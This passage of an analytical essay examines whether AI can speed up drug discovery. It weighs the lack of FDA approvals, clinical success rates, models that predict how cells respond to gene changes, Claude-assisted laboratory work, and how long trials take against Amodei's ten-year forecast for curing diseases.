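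The FDA has approved an AI-discovered treatment, baricitinib for COVID-19, so the broader claim that it never has is wrong unless the speaker means only new molecules. The claim that no such drug has reached the market anywhere is also doubtful now that China has approved Mprosevir, although AI's part in that drug was fairly small.

Even the drugmakers' version may soon be disputed. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, people who count Nimbus's methods as AI will say it is the first approved AI-designed drug. Others will probably have to wait for a drug like rentosertib or GB-0895.

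## What the lack of an approval shows about AI

Critics of the technology leaders often treat the missing FDA approval as evidence that AI does not really work for drugs. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Companies have used AI to design drugs for years.
2. The FDA has not approved any drug that AI designed.
3. If AI could design drugs that work, the FDA would have approved one by now.

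If all three claims are true, AI cannot design drugs that work. The claim about the FDA is correct under the usual definition of an AI-designed drug. The claim that an approval should have come by now is much more doubtful, and people rarely state it, even though the argument depends on it.

### When AI-designed drugs entered trials

DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is usually considered the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia designed it, and its partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma began Phase 1 in Japan in January 2020, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). A drug that entered trials that month would be approved in January 2028 if it took the median of 8 years, or in mid-2030 if it took BIO's average of 10.5 years. The fastest drugs take about 4 years, so an early approval was possible but unlikely. DSP-1181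 itself failed to meet its trial's criteria, and Sumitomo had abandoned it by January 2022.

Most of the others started later. Rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after AI identified its target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. The drug's lead investigator expects approval in late 2029 at the earliest. That would be seven or eight years after the first trial began, which is about normal. So AI may have saved Insilico a lot of time before the trials, but it has not obviously saved any since.

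AI companies also need time to reach a trial. Among those that had reached one, the median time from founding to Phase 1 was 6.5 years. At typical speeds, a company founded at the start of 2015 would begin Phase 1 in mid-2021 and win its first approval in mid-2029.

The critics have a better argument if they look at money instead of years. IntuitionLabs cites one estimate that investors have put roughly $60 billion into AI drug discovery since 2019. It also cites a well-known estimate that an approved drug costs about $2.6 billion, including failures. At that price, $60 billion would pay for about 23 approved drugs. But much of the usual cost comes from late trials that most AI companies have not yet run. Some of the money is also very recent. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, when it had no drug in trials.

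Hassabis expected Isomorphic's first trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. This delay is better evidence against the optimists than the lack of an approval, because it happened in the part of the work that AI is supposed to speed up.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 AI-designed drug candidates have entered human trials and none has won approval. Perhaps AI makes no difference and each candidate has a 10% chance of approval, or perhaps AI doubles the chance to 20%. If all 15 have finished, the chance of no approvals is 0.9^15 (about 21%) in the first case and 0.8^15 (about 4%) in the second. The table compares these chances with those when only three have finished.

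| Candidates that have finished | Chance of no approval if 10% succeed | Chance of no approval if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 21% | 4% |
| Only three | 73% | 51% |

Someone who started out thinking the two success rates were equally likely should be about 85% confident in the lower one after 15 failures, but only 59% confident after three. The lack of an approval is therefore weak evidence until most of the early candidates have finished.

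Even this probably overstates how informative the first few results are, because failures finish sooner than successes. A drug can fail Phase 1 within about two years, while a successful drug typically takes eight years to reach approval. In the early years, nearly every candidate with a final result will be a failure, however good the drugs are.

AI companies work disproportionately on cancer, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, and cancer drugs fail more often than most. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, put the success rate of cancer drugs at 4.1%. If all 15 invented candidates were cancer drugs and all had finished trials, the chance of no approvals would be 53% at that rate. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 28%.

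### How many candidates have finished

In the best count, a team that includes Waqas Haque identified 129 drug candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier, and most were still at an early stage, according to Reuters (reprinted by Ya Libnan).

The team presented the count of 117 in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Five of the seven authors, including Haque, declared no financial ties to industry. Of the 117 candidates, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only 8 Phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs, which dates the data to 1 December 2025. If that date is right, the number grew by 12 in three or four months, about twice as fast as the Reuters figures imply.

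A drug can complete Phase 2 and still fail it. If 40% of the eight drugs passed and 60% of those then passed Phase 3, about two would eventually win approval. At average speeds, a drug that finished Phase 2 in December 2025 would be approved in mid-2030. Zero approvals by December 2026 is therefore roughly what one should expect from this group, whether or not AI works.

Other counts differ a lot. ScienceNews.dk's *Drugs discovered using artificial intelligence have not hit the market* describes an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* that found more than 150 drugs in development that AI had contributed to. Only one had won approval, and its developers had used AI only to analyse the statistics from its trials. IntuitionLabs also cites a tracker that counted over 173 AI-designed drugs in clinical development in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. That growth may be overstated,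 because Singhera and colleagues put the number in trials in 2023 at 67, nearly three times the tracker's figure for that year. The FDA's approval records and the American trial registry don't show whether a company used AI, so anyone counting these drugs has to make their own list.

The 67 belong to a group of 75 AI-derived candidates that had entered trials since 2015, so only eight had left trials by 2023. This group also gives a rough idea of when the lack of an approval would become strong evidence. Most of the 75 should have finished by 2033. If all 75 finished without winning approval anywhere, AI-derived drugs would almost certainly be doing worse than ordinary ones, because 75 candidates with the ordinary 10% success rate would all fail less than once in 2,000 times. Even if all 75 were cancer drugs, which succeed less often, the chance of them all failing would be only about 4%.

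### Success rates so far

Results from the candidates that have finished a trial phase are more useful than the lack of an approval, though there are few of these results. The best-known figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which looked at companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of these companies' molecules had completed Phase 1 and 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs historically, according to *Redefining drug discovery*.

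Luck is not a very plausible explanation for the Phase 1 result. If ordinary drugs pass 65% of the time, a group of 24 would do this well about once in 75 tries. Biased reporting is more plausible, because much of the data came from the companies' own announcements, and companies tend to announce successes more readily than failures. They also used the label "AI-discovered" in different ways.

About 40% of the AI companies' molecules succeeded in Phase 2, which the data firm PitchBook compared with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But PitchBook also noted that AI companies had completed just ten trials. It must have meant Phase 2 trials, since 24 molecules had completed Phase 1, so the 40% probably represents four successes. With a 29% success rate, ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well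 about a third of the time, so "confirm" in the headline is much too strong.

IQVIA has since published a better comparison. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially higher than the rate for programmes without AI at companies of the same kind and size. The two groups had similar success rates in Phase 2, and too few programmes had completed Phase 3 to compare.

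IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which should make its figure more reliable than one based on companies' labels. But the group was small, and companies that use AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to software, such as having richer investors or choosing easier targets. Success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

The lack of a clear Phase 2 advantage fits what Insilico's team wrote in its 2025 paper on rentosertib. IntuitionLabs quotes the team acknowledging that AI-discovered drugs had failed Phase 2 about as often as others. Insilico would benefit from people believing the opposite, so the admission deserves some weight.

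### Why a Phase 1 advantage may not carry over

AI could make a drug much more likely to pass Phase 1 without making it any more likely to pass Phase 2, because Phase 1 mainly tests how well people absorb and tolerate the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on its target treats the disease. Chemists have tested many compounds for absorption and toxicity, at least in the laboratory, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from. For a new target there may be no examples, because nobody has tried a drug against it in people.

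ProMarket puts this more strongly, arguing that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI "has largely conquered the first while barely touching the second". The distinction is right, but "conquered" overstates AI's progress on molecules. In August 2025 Schrödinger dropped one of its drugs after two patients in a Phase 1 trial died from the treatment.

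Companies have also mostly used AI to design molecules rather than to find targets. The largest share of the programmes that IQVIA studied used it this way, typically for a target that scientists already knew. AI probably didn't improve the choice of targets in programmes where people chose them. PitchBook suggested that better targets might explain the high Phase 1 success rate, but that seems unlikely, since many Phase 1 trials use healthy volunteers and can't show whether the target matters to the disease.

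An ordinary success rate in Phase 2 is still better news for AI than it sounds. Roland points out that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, a larger share of them should fail in Phase 2, and this has not happened. In the earlier invented example, half of all candidates pass Phase 1 and 9% succeed overall. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 75% and changed nothing else, 13.5% would succeed. That 50% increase is the same proportional gain as raising the clinical success rate from 8% to Narasimhan's 12%.

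A gain of that size would be hard to detect by counting approvals. With 15 finished candidates, the chance of no approval would be 24% without AI's help and 11% with it. Critics could therefore see no approvals of AI-assisted drugs for years even if AI gives the industry 50% more new drugs.

### Vertex's test of 50 AI companies

According to Ramesh, Leiden told the Wall Street Journal that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had independently generated a working drug. This evidence against AI does not depend on the FDA. 东方财富网 says the companies' task was to analyse the compounds. 金融界 adds that Vertex had looked at most of the companies that claim AI can do the job alone.

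Ramesh also reports that the claim Leiden called "complete BS" was that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. 东方财富网 gives no deadline, while 金融界 reports that Leiden rejected Amodei's timetable of 5 to 10 years. If the claim included a deadline, Leiden may have been rejecting only the timetable, as Ricks and Narasimhan did, and there is little reason to think he meant that AI will never cure most diseases.

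Leiden's reported remarks omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the test, including when it took place, which companies took part, which diseases they worked on, how long they had, and whether they could make and test new molecules. It is also unclear what would have counted as a working drug, which could mean anything from a compound that looks good in a dish to an approved medicine.

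The result could be very bad for the AI companies or mean almost nothing, depending on the task. If the companies had to pick a drug from the 10,000 compounds, there may have been no drug to find, since Vertex's chemists had presumably already searched their own collection. If they had to learn from the data and design something new, they would have needed a laboratory and several years. Vertex might instead have hidden its results for compounds it already knew were good and checked whether the software picked them out. It could score that test without a trial, and 50 failures would be very bad for the AI companies.

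The definition of success matters just as much. If each of the 50 companies had taken one candidate through trials, and one in ten normally succeeds, the chance that all 50 would fail would be about 0.5%. If "working" meant proven in patients and no company had time to start a trial, all 50 were certain to fail. Nobody concluded that chemists were ineffective when Vertex's own scientists produced only one breakthrough drug in the two decades before Leiden arrived.

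Vertex may have spread its evaluations over many years, and AI has improved so quickly that a test from 2020 would show little about the agents that companies use in 2026.

Still, failures by 50 companies are harder to blame on bad suppliers than one or two would be. Vertex also had good reason to want a success, since it could have developed and sold the drug. The test is reasonable evidence that, at the time, whenever that was, a drug company could not give its data to an AI company and get a medicine back.

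The lack of an approval is much weaker evidence about AI that works with chemists, as it does at Novartis and Insilico. It also has little bearing on Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that runs the research itself. By all three accounts, Vertex used AI more or less as a tool for analysing existing data.

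## The argument that biology is too complex

Narasimhan and Ricks base their case largely on how little scientists know about the body. This would remain a serious objection even if the FDA had approved a dozen AI-designed drugs, because all of them might act on targets that biologists already understood. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists understand only a small part of what happens in the human body.
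2. AI predicts well only where it has plenty of good data to learn from.
3. For most of what determines whether a drug helps a patient, those data do not exist.

If all this is true, AI cannot yet predict which drugs will work. Anyone who concludes that most diseases will still be incurable in 2036 must also assume that researchers need to fill these gaps to find good drugs and cannot fill them by then.

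### What "5%" and "a blank page" could mean

*诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) reports that Narasimhan gave 5% as an estimate of how much of biology scientists understand. Ricks guessed 10% to 15% in a podcast interview summarised in DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026). Rich Law wrote in a reply to Amodei's prediction on X, which Marcus reproduces, that data exist for less than 1% of biology. The highest of these figures is more than ten times the lowest, although Law was talking about data and the other two about understanding. The guesses would probably be closer together if anyone had measured how much of biology scientists understand.

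How much of biology researchers understand is hard to measure, because it depends on what they count. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, writes that researchers can detect disease-causing mutations in more than 8,000 of the roughly 20,000 human genes. By that count, they know something medically important about 40% of human genes, but treatments are available for fewer than 5% of those 8,000.

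The percentages are best read as a vivid way of saying "not much". Ricks was more specific when he said that what is missing is mainly an understanding of how different cells, tissues and organs affect one another. This also makes sense of his "blank page", since biologists have a long list of the body's parts, including nearly all the genes, but know much less about how the parts work together.

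An average also hides big differences between diseases. Biologists have known since 1989 which faulty gene causes cystic fibrosis, and most patients now have good drugs for it. Nobody has found a similar cause of depression. Even if the 5% figure were right, scientists could know enough to cure many single-gene diseases and still have little idea what to do about most of the diseases in Amodei's video.

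### Protein structure, where AI had the data

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can predict biology well, and its history fits the executives' second premise. Biologists spent decades working out protein shapes by experiment, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals. A single structure could take a doctoral student years. From 1971 researchers put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on around 170,000 of these structures. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two units in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

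Structure prediction also had a clear right answer. Every two years, teams competed to predict structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published, so everyone could see which methods worked.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures well even though scientists still cannot fully explain how a protein finds its shape so quickly. Good prediction therefore doesn't always require the kind of understanding that Narasimhan says is missing. The shortage of data is a more serious problem than this lack of understanding.

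In the interview that Fortune covered in March, Ricks accepted that machines predict protein structures well but called this "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery. This number also sounds invented, but the limitation is real. Chemists cannot tell from the shape of the enzyme K-12 targets whether it causes the scarring, whether another enzyme would take over once K-12 blocks it, or whether healthy organs need it for something else.

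The vault particle is an extreme example, because researchers know its structure in detail but still don't know its function. The mammalian vault consists of 78 copies of one protein arranged in two half-shells, and mice missing individual parts of it can survive, according to Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues, in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*.

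Greka, a physician and cell biologist at Harvard and the Broad Institute, describes a project in which AlphaFold helped a lot, but only at a late stage. Greka's team was studying a family with an inherited kidney disease, in which a single wrong letter in the DNA leads to a toxic protein that builds up in kidney cells. The team took more than five years to discover that another molecule, a cargo receptor, was trapping the toxic protein inside the cells. Only then could they use AlphaFold to see the receptor's pocket and design a drug candidate to fit it. That work took unusually little time. The candidate cleared the toxic protein from human cells and mice, and the team is preparing to test it in patients.

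If AlphaFold had existed at the start of the project, the team would still have needed most of those five years. But the team later linked the same receptors to disorders beyond the original rare disease, and Greka estimates that drugs acting on them could eventually treat more than 50 diseases. If many diseases share targets like this, researchers could treat thousands of diseases without finding a separate target for each.

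### Predicting how cells respond

Researchers would like to predict how a cell will respond when they block a given protein, so they can choose targets faster. They can collect data by using CRISPR to turn a gene up or down, which biologists call a perturbation, and measuring how active the cell's other genes become. A good model would learn from thousands of these experiments to predict the results of new ones, such as whether turning down the gene for K-12's enzyme makes a scarring kidney cell behave more like a healthy one.

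Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well AI predicts the effects of altering genes in cells in a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*. They compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five of the models were foundation models, which learn from data on huge numbers of cells before being adapted to a particular task. One simple method predicted the effect of altering two genes by adding up the effects of altering each alone. None of the seven models beat the simple methods. Broader benchmarks have found much the same, according to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026).

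This was a poor result for deep learning because adding up the effects of altering each gene alone can never predict what happens when genes interact. If altering either gene alone does nothing, but altering both kills the cell, the simple method predicts a healthy cell. A model that had learned how cells work should have had its biggest advantage in such cases.

Several papers from 2026 revise this picture slightly. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts effects across different kinds of cell. It was better than every simple method at telling the effects of different perturbations apart. On this measure, it scored 0.749 in a leukaemia cell line, against 0.709 for copying the same perturbation's effects in other cells. In a stem cell line, it scored 0.644 against 0.569. But it came first in only 5 of 12 comparisons once the simple methods were included. In the stem cells, all five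 deep-learning models also had errors at least ten times as large as those of a method that predicted the average untreated cell.

Researchers disagree about whether the simple methods are as good as they seem. *Learning Perturbation-Specific Representations through Conditional Energy Prior for Cellular Response Prediction* (2026) found that they capture general patterns of gene activity but struggle to predict the changes a perturbation causes. They may mostly be tracking the housekeeping genes that keep any cell running. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found the opposite on one large dataset, where a trivial linear method beat every deep model at predicting those changes. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes a deep model that beat several simple methods. The same researchers developed and tested the model, which is a reason for some caution,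 but the first paper also found that it did better than others of its type.

Deep learning therefore now sometimes beats simple methods at this task, but no model has yet done for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found only modest correlations between predicted and actual changes for every model it covered, and the worst results came from a genome-wide dataset.

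A lack of data may be only part of the reason, because current methods fail to extract a good deal of the useful information in existing data. *The Delta Gap* includes a method that predicts a gene's effect by copying the results of the past experiments it estimates to be most similar. The method scored about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect, but it would have scored 0.59 if it had always picked the experiments that were actually most similar. Better AI could therefore help before anyone runs another experiment. General-purpose models might help too. In one test in the harmonised benchmark, gene descriptions that language models had turned into numbers were particularly useful for predicting which genes would respond.

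Even a perfect model of these experiments would not refute much of the executives' argument, because a cell in a dish has no immune system, liver or brain around it. Such a model would help researchers discard bad targets, but they would still have to test in patients whether drugs aimed at the remaining targets treat the disease.

### Why the choice of target matters so much

Leiden compares choosing the wrong target to hitting five bull's-eyes in a darts tournament and then discovering they were on the wrong board. Evidence from human genetics seems to be the best way to avoid this mistake. Some people are born with a weaker version of a protein, which is much like taking a low dose of a drug that blocks it for life. If they get a disease less often, the protein is probably worth blocking.

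In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Minikel and colleagues estimated that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from human trials to approval if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible, but it depended little on how strongly the genetic variant affected the disease. This is encouraging for common diseases, because most variants linked to them have only small effects.

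If drugs without genetic support succeed 8% of the time, a 2.6-fold increase would bring the rate to about 21%. That would be a much bigger improvement than Narasimhan hopes to get from AI. But nearly four in five of the drugs would still fail, so genetic support does not solve the problem of limited understanding.

Regeneron's work on obesity illustrates both the method and its limits. Its researchers analysed the genes and health records of about 645,000 people and found that those with a non-working copy of the gene GPR75 had roughly 54% lower odds of obesity. They confirmed the effect in mice and began looking for drugs that would imitate it, according to DeepTech深科技's *手握1000项专利的“药物狂人”,为何在AI制药时代选择逆行?* (2026). That work is still at an early stage. A drug started at age 50 may not have the same effect as a gene variant present from birth, and it may have side effects that the variant does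 not.

Vertex's success rate of over 70% is far higher than one would expect from genetic evidence alone, probably in part because the company often works on targets that have already succeeded. Leiden writes that it keeps trying to replace its own medicines with better ones for the same disease. Its best-known products are cystic fibrosis drugs that all act on the same faulty protein. After the first one worked, the later ones were much less likely to have the wrong target.

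The figure also depends on what counts as success. If 70% of Vertex's drugs passed each phase of trials, about 34% would get through all three. That would still be several times the industry average, but much less remarkable than 70% of drugs reaching approval.

Other large companies have also moved towards targets that their competitors are working on. In 2000, about 16% of drug projects at the ten largest companies were aimed at targets that more than five companies were pursuing. By 2020 this had risen to 68%, according to a 2023 study that DeepTech深科技 cites. Success rates did not improve over the period, so a target's popularity evidently doesn't show that it has been validated. The crowding also suggests that good new targets are scarce, which supports the executives' view of where the difficulty lies.

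AI can help to find them. Regeneron has genetic data on more than 3 million people and uses machine learning to look for links between gene variants and disease. In this case, plentiful data about human biology do exist, at least for the companies that have paid to collect them.

### Whether AI can help produce the missing data

Amodei says AI will address the shortage of data by running experiments that produce more. Ricks wants something similar. In the podcast interview, he argued that humanity may need to understand more than 50% of biology before AI can reliably predict how complex living systems behave. To get there, he proposed robotic laboratories that run day and night and use each result to improve the models. He thought a public body such as the US National Institutes of Health might be better placed than a company to do this work.

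Greka also thinks existing tools can produce the data. The plan is to introduce thousands of known disease-causing mutations into many types of human cell, measure how the cells respond, and train models on the results. Greka is very optimistic about this and expects that researchers will eventually be able to treat all human diseases, but does not set a ten-year deadline.

Turning off each of 20,000 genes in each of 200 types of cell would mean testing 4 million combinations, but researchers can already test thousands of genes in one pooled experiment. Testing every pair of genes would mean about 200 million combinations for a single type of cell, or 40 billion for all 200. Nobody will test all of those, so AI would have to choose the informative ones and predict the rest. The quality of its choices therefore matters at least as much as the number of robots.

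The quality of the data is also a problem. Greka warns that a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, may not get the same results as one in Cambridge, England, even if both follow the same protocol. A model trained on both sets of results may treat differences between laboratories as differences between cells. A large automated laboratory with strict procedures could reduce this problem, which gives Ricks's proposal an advantage over pooling existing results.

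### What AI has contributed in the laboratory

*Investigating vault particles with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of what an AI agent can now do alongside scientists. Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein. It then helped the team design DNA for 44 candidates, eight of which formed vaults in bacteria. The team examined one of these vaults closely and found 96 copies of the protein and about 25% more room inside than in a human vault.

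Claude also suggested loading the contents of broken cells directly into the device that separates the particles, which cut purification from three days to 90 minutes. Under human guidance, Claude processed the microscope data and produced a first complete structure in 34 hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026). The whole project took less than four months.

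This help with laboratory work goes well beyond analysing a dataset supplied by others. It did not reveal what vaults are for, though the authors hope that studying the simpler bacterial versions will. The agents behind Anthropic's enzyme discovery needed less guidance, only "high-level direction" according to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), but the function of that system is also unknown.

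A result from August is closer to medicine. Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. This is an early step in making some drugs, and it used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, according to *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. At the lower rate, a laboratory testing ten designs would usually have a better than 90% chance of finding one that sticks. But people gave Claude the targets, so this is more evidence that AI is good at designing molecules, which the drug executives mostly accept.

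Google and Yale University reported a result in October 2025 that bears more directly on their argument. A language model trained on single-cell data searched more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a low level of a certain immune signal was already present. It picked silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug that nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells of a type missing from the model's training data, the drug and the signal together increased the relevant marker by about 50%.

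Here AI correctly predicted how cells would respond to a drug, which the third premise suggests it should struggle to do. But this is one success, and a model can make a few excellent predictions while doing badly on average, as the benchmarks suggest most models do. The result was also in cells, and many drugs that work in cells don't work in patients.

Anthropic and Google both profit when people believe their models can do science, and they chose which results to publicise. None of their examples so far includes a new target that has helped a patient. But all of them are recent, and the agents that did the vault work are much more capable than anything available two or three years earlier. The examples are better evidence against the claim that AI can only summarise what biologists already know than for a ten-year deadline.

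### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have often treated diseases successfully without understanding why the treatments worked. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists worked out its main mechanism only in the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for over half a century and still argue about how it works. These examples make it hard to argue that researchers must understand most of the body before they can cure its diseases.

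Lilly's own most successful drugs are a partial example, because scientists knew why they should lower blood sugar but learned about several of their other benefits from patients. The drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar but breaks down within minutes. Researchers found a longer-lasting equivalent in the saliva of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard, and used it to develop an early diabetes drug. By 2006, patients were noticing that they also lost weight. The newer drugs seem to reduce inflammation as well, in some cases before patients have lost much weight, and Ricks says the mechanism still needs research.

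But such discoveries depend on giving drugs to people and seeing what happens, so researchers can do without understanding the biology only if they have plenty of human evidence. AI might make lucky observations more common by searching health records for unexpected benefits, though researchers would have to check each one in a trial.

Many would turn out to be false. Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide, its GLP-1 drug, against Alzheimer's disease in two trials with a total of 3,808 participants. Some biological markers of the disease improved, but the drug did not significantly slow patients' decline.

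### How quickly the gaps could close

According to 赵, Narasimhan says his disagreement with the AI industry is about how long it will take to fill the gaps in what people know about the body. This framing is more useful than the 5% figure, because how little people know now does not determine how fast knowledge will grow.

Suppose, for illustration, that scientists' understanding of biology normally doubles every 25 years, and that AI makes it grow ten times as fast, as Amodei expects. It would then double every two and a half years. Reaching the 50% that Ricks considers necessary would take five years from 12.5%, the middle of his range, and a little over eight from Narasimhan's 5%. So someone could accept either man's estimate of current understanding and still think Amodei's timetable possible. If AI only doubled the normal speed, the same progress would take 25 years from Ricks's starting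 point and about 42 from Narasimhan's.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up research, and there is little evidence on that. Claude made the vault purification far more than ten times as fast, but that step is a small part of a research project. Amodei also says the larger acceleration depends on AI that does not exist yet, a condition he repeated on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

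Even in the fast version of the example, where the acceleration starts in December 2026, researchers would reach 50% at the end of 2031 or early in 2035. They could start developing a drug for each disease as soon as they understood it. But for a disease they understood only in 2035, they would have less than two years to design a drug and test it in people before Amodei's deadline.

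## The argument that human trials cannot be rushed

Even if AI identified the right target for every disease, researchers would still have to test the drugs in people. Ricks called this the slowest part of the project. MIT Technology Review called Amodei's deadline impossible because no algorithm can skip the typical seven years of human testing, according to Newsroom America. Amodei accepts that trials take time, but on the day Anthropic's shares began trading he added that "these processes can be substantially accelerated by AI", as quoted in the Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted. The two sides therefore disagree about how much AI can shorten the seven years of testing.

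### What sets the length of a trial

A trial's length depends mainly on how many patients it needs, how fast doctors can recruit them, and how long the outcome takes to appear. A heart disease trial that Novartis finished in 2026 illustrates all three.

Novartis was testing pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. Roughly one person in five has a high level, almost entirely for genetic reasons, and such people have more heart attacks, according to epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026). In an earlier trial with 286 patients, the drug had lowered Lp(a) by 72% to 80%, depending on the dose. But too few heart attacks occur in a trial of that size to show whether the drug prevents them, which is what matters to patients.

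For Phase 3, doctors therefore randomly assigned 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease to monthly injections of pelacarsen or a placebo. According to *RNA-Based Therapies for Lipoprotein(a) Reduction*, the trial would run until about 993 patients had had a heart attack or stroke, needed an urgent operation on a blocked artery, or died of cardiovascular causes, and researchers would follow every patient for at least two and a half years.

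Nobody can fix the end date of such a trial in advance. If 3% of the 8,323 patients have one of these events each year, that makes about 250 events a year, and the trial needs about four years to reach 993. If only 2% do, it needs six. The events seem to have come more slowly than Novartis planned. *Treatment of Lp(a)* describes an earlier plan with 7,680 patients and a completion date of May 2025. MedPath's *Novartis extends timeline for pelacarsen phase 3 cardiovascular trial to 2026* reports that Novartis later moved the results to 2026 because of the rate of events. The trial took seven years and recruited in 42 countries, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

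Events would have accumulated faster with more patients, but Novartis would have needed time and money to recruit them, and the minimum of two and a half years would still have applied.

AI can speed up a trial's paperwork. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, a guest told the host, John Collison, that the report on a clinical study normally takes about nine weeks to write. Claude wrote one in five minutes, and a person then took a few days to check it. Nine weeks is only about 2.5% of a seven-year trial, so writing the report faster saves little of the total time.

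### Novartis's timetable

Narasimhan's own targets depend on faster trials. Novartis expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 within a decade, Stenlund reports. About four of the 12 years come before human testing, and the company thinks AI could save up to two of those. To reach the target without faster trials or review, AI would have to eliminate the preclinical work entirely. If it saves two years before the trials, Novartis must still cut the trials and the regulator's review from about eight years to six.

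According to 赵, Narasimhan thinks even this four-year saving will take ten years to achieve. A project started today would therefore get only part of the benefit.

His other target is to raise the clinical success rate from 8%, the industry average according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026), to 12%. Companies would then need an average of 8.3 candidates for each approval instead of 12.5. This would not shorten any trial, but it would improve the odds of having an approved drug for a given disease by a given date. For a 90% chance of at least one approval, researchers would have to test about 28 candidates side by side at the old rate and about 18 at the new one, assuming that the candidates succeed or fail independently. In practice, the numbers would be higher because several drugs for one disease often share a target and fail together.

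The table gives the latest date a drug could enter Phase 1 and still win approval by November 2036, the deadline Amodei gave in the investor video.

| Time from first human trial to approval | Latest start of Phase 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 years, about the fastest on record in *Timelines of translational science* | November 2032 |
| 7 years, MIT Technology Review's figure | November 2029 |
| 8 years, the median in *Timelines of translational science* | November 2028 |
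| 10.5 years, BIO's average | May 2026, already past |

To produce a drug by the end of 2036, a project would have to start by late 2027, allowing two years for preclinical work and seven for human testing. Powerful AI may not exist by then. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years. If it arrived in February 2028, its first drugs would enter trials in early 2030, a few months too late. At today's speeds, most of the new medicines of 2036 will be ones companies are already working on. Amodei's forecast depends on much faster trials, and he argues that they will come.

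### Better drugs and smaller trials

In his essay, Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to be sure it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, researchers can tell sooner. He thinks the whole process could take about a year per drug, leaving time for a few attempts within the decade.

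The statistics support him on the size of trials. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2(z1 + z2)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, δ is the true difference between the groups' averages, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients' results vary. z1 depends on how strict the test is. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level, at which a drug with no effect would appear to help or harm patients in one trial in 20. z2 depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. It is 1.28 for a power of 90%.

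The formula gives about 526 patients per group for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and about 132 for an effect of 0.4. Because it divides by the square of δ, a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is realistic for a disease like Alzheimer's. In the main trial of lecanemab, which the FDA approved in 2023, 1,795 patients took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

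Trials that count heart attacks also need fewer events when the drug is more effective. By a standard approximation, researchers need about 840 events to detect a drug that cuts the risk by a fifth, but only about 90 for a drug that halves it. If 3% of untreated patients had an event each year, a trial as large as Novartis's would record those 90 events in about six months.

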